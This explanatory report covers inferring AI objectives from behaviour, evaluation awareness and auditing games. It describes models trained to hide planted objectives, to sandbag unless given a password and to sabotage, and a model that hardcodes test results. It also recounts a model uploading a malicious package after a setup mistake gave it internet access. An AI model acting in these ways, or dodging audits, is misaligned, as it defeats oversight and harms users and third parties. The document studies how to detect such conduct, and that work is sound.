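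Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their main theorem as a test for candidate rewards. Let *R* list the reward for each state. Let *P* hold the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy, and *P*ₐ the same probabilities when it takes action *a* instead. The policy is optimal for *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

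(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

The product (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* gives the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state. The condition therefore means the agent never gains by taking another action once and then returning to its policy.

The argument that behavior in one environment does not reveal the objective has three premises:

1. The investigator knows the environment and what the agent does in every state.
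2. The agent behaves optimally for its true reward.
3. Some other reward, different in a way that matters, also passes the test.

The reward function *R* = 0 is consistent with any behavior, because every action is optimal when all actions earn the same reward. Less trivial reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart. In the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" are both consistent with the agent's behavior on those levels, and so is any weighted mixture of the two.

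More rivals appear if rewards can depend on the step from one state to another. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace the reward for a step from *s* to *s*′ with

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

without changing which policies are optimal. This is potential shaping. Over a whole run, what the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, provided that the potential is zero wherever a run can end, and that amount is the same for every policy.

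Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel at the gate, which ends the job, or enter the lobby and hand over the parcel there. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 10 for the lobby and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| leave the parcel at the gate | 4 | 4 |
| enter the lobby | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| hand over the parcel in the lobby | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| wait in the lobby | 0 | 0 + 5 − 10 = −5 |

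The robot goes through the lobby under both rewards, because delivering that way is worth 5 and using the gate is worth 4. But the original reward favors delivery, while the shaped one rewards entering the lobby and penalizes waiting there.

Someone can ignore the difference between the two rewards when predicting this robot, but not when using one of them to predict another robot. For a more impatient robot with γ = 0.3, delivery through the lobby is worth only 3 under the original reward, so that robot would use the gate. Under the shaped reward, it would still enter the lobby.

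### What chosen environments recover

Amin and Singh separate differences in reward that could never affect behavior, such as its units, from differences that another environment would reveal. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may also value a square *y* on the way, but its behavior in this maze cannot show whether it does. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which shows that it values both squares and roughly how their values compare.

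If the experimenter can set every transition probability, very few environments are enough.

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent choose in each pair between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each such environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar knockout finds the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α for each state by binary search until the agent is indifferent.

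The method recovers the reward of every state up to scale and an added constant, unless all the rewards are equal. For 1,024 states, it uses 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to estimate all the other rewards to within 1% of the range between the best and worst rewards.

This requires an agent that behaves optimally even in environments it has never seen, an investigator who sees its whole policy, and rewards that depend only on the state. The last condition excludes the delivery robot's shaped reward. No redesign of the building would distinguish that robot's two rewards, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities.

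An experimenter with less control can still learn a lot. One simple strategy is to choose each new environment so that it is guaranteed to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Amin and Singh proved that this strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. They also tested methods that use a single environment. In 10-by-10 mazes with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best single-maze method they tried had an average worst error of more than 5.

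Agents that choose partly at random reveal more about their objectives than optimal agents do, because how often they choose each action shows how much better one action is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, uses this to resolve much of the ambiguity. It would not help with the delivery robot in a single building, because the lobby is better than the gate by exactly 1 under both rewards.

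### Goals and the competence to pursue them

Neural networks and people make mistakes, so an investigator may not know how well an agent pursues its objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits behavior into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into a policy. The pair explains a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward can explain any policy when paired with some planner, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce π.

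The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and argue that this does not help:

1. The investigator knows the environment and the complete policy π, but nothing else about the agent.
2. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short program. No pair that explains π can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
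3. Given π, a short program can also build empty explanations. One combines zero reward with a planner that always follows π. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, with a planner that maximizes immediate reward.
4. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Every explanation also has an opposite explanation that is hardly any longer. The password assistant might refuse because it wants to keep the password secret and is good at it, or because it wants to reveal the password and always does whatever serves that aim worst. Observing it in more environments would not show which explanation is right, since both predict the same behavior in all of them.

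Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to describe many human biases. That argument is about people, and a network's objective might be simpler. Even without the conjecture, the mirror image shows that simplicity alone cannot determine an agent's objective.

In practice nobody believes the mirror image, because we assume that agents are at least roughly competent. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from observing the behavior. The experiment with the moved coin also relied on it, since an agent that wanted the coin but could not recognize it away from the end of the level might have run past it too. An investigator who knows how developers trained the network, or who can examine its internals, also has evidence that the argument leaves out.

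### Recovering what an agent knows

If the investigator knows the goals, behavior can reveal the agent's model of the world instead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that accept a goal as input, such as a sequence of states to reach. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to *n* successive parts, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

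To estimate the probability *P* that an action has a certain result, the investigator gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Roughly, the agent can aim for the result to occur at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so the value of *k* at which its choice switches reveals *P*. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

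√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *P* = 0.3 and 0.0047 when *P* = 0.001. The second bound is nearly five times the probability itself, so such an agent need not have learned that the rare event can happen. The behavior of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals gives no information about these probabilities.

In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, provided that it did well on average. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, from 2026, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.)

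| Result | What the investigator has | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | an optimal agent's policy in freely chosen environments | each state's reward, up to scale and a constant |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | the policy of an agent of unknown competence | nothing definite about the reward, even with a preference for simplicity |
| Richens and colleagues | a competent agent's policy for many known goals | the environment's transition probabilities, within an error bound |

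A recovered world model would help an auditor predict what plans an agent could make. It would not expose a hidden objective, because the investigator supplies the goals. An agent that secretly worked against some of those goals would violate the method's assumption that the agent is competent.

### Behavior that depends on the test

Amin and Singh's method needs highly artificial environments, which are the ones an agent could most easily recognize as tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this problem. A hypothesis θ about a model's objectives or norms determines π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability that the model gives reply *a* after the conversation *h* when it also has further information *z*. A model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on a signal *z* that has positive mutual information with whether a test is under way.

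This applies even if the model doesn't reason about being tested. In Santos-Grueiro's example, three robots cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. The first robot avoids lava everywhere, the second depends on the guardrails to find its way, and the third takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. All three cross safely in the tests.

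The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that gives each possible test record the same probability as the true hypothesis does. Santos-Grueiro's theorem is conditional on three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behavior only in a finite set of conversations.
2. Some hypotheses allow the model's behavior to depend on *z*.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the tested conversations but disagree on others.

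Therefore, no test limited to those conversations can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a test record depends only on the evaluator's messages, the signal and the model's replies. The model gives the same replies during tests under both hypotheses, so each record is equally probable under both.

This proof adds very little to the fact that finite tests leave some inputs untried. It assumes that two hypotheses agree on the tests and disagree elsewhere, which is most of the conclusion. The proof does not require the replies to depend on *z*, so it also applies to an assistant that ignores all signs of testing and discloses its password when given one phrase that the tests did not include.

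Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse in ways the theorem does not cover. A secret phrase may affect one conversation in a billion, whereas a model that behaves well only in tests may misbehave in every conversation outside them. Random sampling cannot bound that error, because the tests no longer come from the same distribution as real use. If *z* is something outside the conversation, such as the account that sends it, even testing every possible conversation would not be enough.

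Santos-Grueiro's second result is more useful because it shows what better tests could achieve. Let *I* be the mutual information, in nats, between everything the model observes and whether it is in a test or in real use, with both equally likely. The probability of any kind of reply can differ between tests and use by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is zero, the model cannot behave differently in the two settings. The bound guarantees a difference of at most one percentage point only if *I* is at most 0.00005, so even faint clues about the setting can rule out that guarantee.

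### How well models recognize tests

Current tests are nowhere near that standard. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (September 2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The suite had 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need, because questions that worked well for one model could fail with another.

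Each model's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores that high are possible only if the two kinds of transcript differ a great deal. At 0.76, some behavior could be 31 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other, and at 0.89 the difference could be 53 points.

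Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Models released since are probably even better. But the real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. The ratings also depended on which model wrote the transcript.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a later finding by Knecht and others that the awareness a model states has limited effect on its behavior. These results are a good reason not to treat every model that recognizes tests as deceptive, but they are weaker evidence about models that recognize tests without saying so. Li and colleagues note that models without written reasoning mention being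 in a test less than 1% of the time, though they do not clearly behave as if unaware.

### False answers to queries

If a model gives a reply only because it is being tested, that reply is a false answer for an investigator who wants to know how the model behaves in real use. Learning theory has results on learning from false answers. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) let an adversary choose which strings get wrong answers. Unlike random noise, these errors persist, so repeating a question does not help.

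They proved that finite automata remain learnable in polynomial time if the teacher still answers equivalence queries truthfully. The time may also grow with *L*, the number of strings with wrong answers plus their total length. The membership answers describe a second automaton, equal to the target except on those strings. A finite list of exceptions makes an automaton only moderately larger, so the learner can run L\* on this second automaton. Each counterexample then either helps the learner find the second automaton or contradicts a membership answer, which must be false. The learner corrects that answer and starts again, at most once for each false answer.

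Without a truthful teacher, an auditor who looks for counterexamples by making more membership queries gets all the evidence from the second automaton. Suppose the assistant refuses after its secret phrase whenever it detects a test. This makes only one answer false, but without a teacher, even a learner that tries every phrase would conclude that the assistant always refuses. If a model behaves differently in all tests, *L* is also far too large for the theorem to help.

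The owner of a system can cause the same problem by changing it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a study of Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm changed without notice. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that answers an auditor honestly and then switches to another model. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, because the auditor could repeat them, but it may answer any other query differently.

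Suppose the auditor wants to know the difference between two groups' approval rates, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the fractions of each group that the auditor has asked about. Godinot and colleagues proved that if the company's models can fit any pattern of answers, the possible values after the switch span a range of

2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

If the auditor checks 10% of each group and finds equal approval rates, the company can still approve everyone else in one group and reject everyone else in the other. The overall approval rates would then differ by 0.9, in favor of whichever group the company chose. The range of possible differences depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asks about, so no way of choosing those people narrows it more than picking them at random.

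Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can memorize any moderately large set of answers and still predict well elsewhere, and they conclude that it applies to today's large models. Their experiments support the general trend that more flexible models are easier to manipulate, but included only linear models, perceptrons and two kinds of decision-tree model, tested on three small or medium-sized tabular datasets.

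A company could rule out such a switch by committing in advance to a fixed set of weights. This would not help with an evaluation-aware model, because the same weights produce both kinds of behavior.

### Better disguises and internal evidence

Auditors can respond by making tests harder to recognize. In one method, which Li and colleagues attribute to Williams and others, auditors take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. But when Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, how test-like it looked still depended on which model had written the original. Real conversations also rarely contain the situations that auditors worry about most, such as a chance to do serious damage without anyone noticing.

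It is hard to verify that a test has been disguised successfully. Li and colleagues treat a model's score when asked directly as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, but this relies on the untested assumption that the model answers honestly. Even a perfect disguise would only restore the guarantees of random sampling, and random sampling would still miss a five-token phrase.

White-box access also lets an auditor examine and alter a model's activations. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers found signs of evaluation awareness in a model's activations, and others in which strengthening or removing those signs changed safety-relevant behavior. An auditor could run the same test with and without the model's apparent recognition of it. If the behavior changes, the auditor has good evidence that it depended on the test. If it does not, the model may be consistent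 or may be relying on another clue the auditor has not found.

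## What audits of models with planted objectives have found

Researchers can test how well audits work by planting an objective in a model and challenging auditors to discover it. In such an auditing game, someone knows the planted objective and can grade the auditors' reports. This grader partly replaces the teacher in Angluin's model, but usually gives a verdict only once, after the investigation ends, and provides no counterexamples.

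### One objective behind dozens of habits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. The objective was to do whatever earns high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's replies during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the objective was planted. The model's training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others harmful, such as an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

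Noticing one habit, such as the chocolate, was not enough to win, because auditors had to find the motive behind all the habits. A model with that motive should also exploit the five biases it never practiced, which a list of its 47 habits would not predict. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* by planting the same objective in a Llama model. The model did exploit biases that had been held back from its later training.

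Sheshadri and colleagues report in their AuditBench paper that three of the four teams found the objective. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this game relied crucially on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that interpretability tools helped by leading auditors back to that data. Since the planted documents explain the biases in plain language, an auditor who can search them has a much easier problem than one who must infer the objective from queries.

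Marks and colleagues also tried two black-box methods. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. The other had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4% of samples did. In the Llama replication, which drew 100 samples with each method, both rates were close to zero. The drop for the third-person method is clearly real, because a rate of 11.4% would almost never produce 100 failures in a row. A rate of 1.2% would produce them 30% of the time, so the result for the user-message method is only weak evidence of a drop.

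### Agents that can play more than once

Unlike a human team, an AI agent can play the same auditing game repeatedly without remembering the answer, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds. In July 2025, Anthropic presented three auditing agents, each with a different task.

The first agent played Marks and colleagues' game with tools for chatting with the model, examining its internals and searching its training data. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and one of its main problems was fixating on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. The combined search therefore probably did worse than many independent runs would allow, either because the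 runs made the same mistakes or because the search did not always identify a correct answer that a run had found. Anthropic warns that these rates may not be representative because it developed and tested the agent on the same game.

The second agent received a description of a behavior and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying, and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. The three games differ too much to compare the rates directly, but testing a given hypothesis should be easier than thinking of the right one.

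Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the motive without the training data. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, uses two modified copies of the target model. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With this tool, an agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other interpretability tools. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 13% because the agent differed from the one Anthropic used in 2025. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations that identified this as a known reward-model bias.

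The researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented study, did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. The agents with access to both seemed to assume that the problem came from the later data and mostly searched there.

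In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model report what it has learned. With the add-on, the Llama replication reported 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them. These reports would give an auditor only a partial description of the model's behavior.

### AuditBench and its 56 targets

AuditBench allows a broader comparison of tools because it combines 14 behaviors with four training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigate the resulting 56 models. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and a language model that knew the answer checked whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

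| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

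An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviors could submit ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than agents did with any of these tools. Much of the difficulty must therefore be in thinking of the right hypothesis.

The three best tools need only black-box access. Their advantage comes from the helper, which writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and collects the results. Without it, the agent used the same methods poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it, and when it could set the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

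Sometimes the target model's output suggested a hypothesis the agent was missing. One of the behaviors is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, so an agent that chats as an ordinary user sees nothing unusual. When the agent had the model write user messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Having the model write user messages avoids the exhaustive search that a combination lock requires, but only if training has made the model likely to write the trigger itself.

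White-box tools could also provide good evidence, but the agent did not always use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into interpretable features, found features related to competitive programming in this model, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Other tools were misleading. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, so the low scores do not show that the models' internals lacked the information.

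The training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Half the models learned their behavior from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, and 22.2% of the time on those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

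Text continuation, the best tool overall, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the other two groups. This makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own behavior may write similar documents when it continues raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues say no one knows which of these training methods best represents how hard future models will be to audit.

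Shenoy and colleagues' add-on raised the agent's success rate on AuditBench to 59%. They compared this with 53% for the next-best tool, but text continuation reaches 58.0% in the benchmark's current figures, so the add-on's lead may be negligible.

### Telling dangerous models from harmless ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and the agent always submits ten guesses, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model. Two other experiments included harmless models.

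In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent tested the models with about 700 different starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five correctly. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

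The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always mentioned the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out of its overall summaries. The sabotage was also hard to see in the average scores, because all five models often misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A single clear act of sabotage disproves the description "this model is harmless", but it barely changes an average over thousands of conversations.

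Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities in a test. Two of the five models did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits that made them look suspicious. A team of auditors spent 160 person-hours querying the models and examining their activations. The team classified only one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

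The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, the same score as labeling every model a sandbagger.

A wrong answer looks the same whether a model cannot solve a problem or is holding back (sandbagging). Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between goals and competence. Training can help resolve it by serving as a new kind of query. The auditor trains the model on a correct answer and checks whether its performance jumps. Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

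The two games had opposite results, but the saboteurs made no special effort to avoid detection, while the team that built the sandbagging models was trying to defeat the auditors. Each game had only five models and one auditor or team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

### What a clean audit would mean

Audits of ordinary models have no planted objective to find. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar introduced such an audit in *Gram*. They placed Gemini models in 17 simulated work scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of runs, often because they took role-playing or task completion too far. The rate tended to fall close to zero when the scenarios were more realistic and had fewer nudges toward misbehavior.

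| Audit | Question for the auditor | Evidence available | Who could confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first agent | What is this model's objective? | chat, internals and training data | researchers who knew the planted objective |
| AuditBench | What is this model's hidden behavior? | chat plus one extra tool | a language model with the answer |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Which of the five models are saboteurs? | automated test conversations | researchers who had trained the models |
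| Taylor and colleagues | Which of the five models are sandbagging? | chat and internals, later also training | a referee |
| Gram | How often do these models commit sabotage? | simulated work | no one |

In the first four audits, the experimenters chose the right answer in advance. Success therefore shows that an auditor can recover the kinds of objective or behavior that researchers have thought of and know how to plant. Even for these kinds, success rates on new targets may be somewhat lower than the reported rates. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models and included those models in the results.

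Rates from real audits are also hard to interpret on their own. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 regressed slightly on overall misaligned behavior in its automated audit. Such scores can show that one model did worse than another on the same tests, but Treutlein and colleagues caution that the absolute values are not meaningful because they depend on an arbitrary mix of prompts designed to provoke misbehavior.

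Suppose an audit of an unknown model covers 2,100 random conversations and finds no misbehavior. If the auditor would have recognized every instance, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of misbehavior at no more than about 0.14% in conversations of the same kind. The bound does not apply to other situations, and no one can answer the equivalence query "Is this model free of hidden objectives?"

An auditor could try to use the detection rate from an auditing game to estimate the risk that remains after an audit finds nothing. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that audits find 58% of these objectives and never report one in a model that has none. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has a hidden objective falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to about 8%. Both estimates assume that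 unknown objectives are as easy to find as planted ones.

### Are real objectives easier to find?

Planted objectives may make audits look worse than they are. An objective that developed during ordinary training might influence a model in many situations, and no one would have deliberately trained the model to deny it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that learn to by accident. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally just by chatting, because these behaviors appear in ordinary replies.

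But there is also reason to expect real objectives to be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internals. An objective that emerged gradually from all of a model's training might leave less obvious traces.

Incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 show that an audit can miss a behavior even when it is easy to trigger. Claude models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup mistake gave the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic says its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. When its researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely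 harmful action in about 80% of runs.

At that rate, two runs would have a 96% chance of revealing the behavior. However, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task and attributed the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, so this was not a hidden objective like those in the games. The behavior was easy to trigger once researchers knew which situation to create, but they learned this from the incident and not from an audit. The case therefore only partly supports the argument that real problems are easier to find.

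Anthropic has since added tests for this situation and expects that other gaps remain. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the recreated exercise. They did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the results don't show what the models would do on the real internet.
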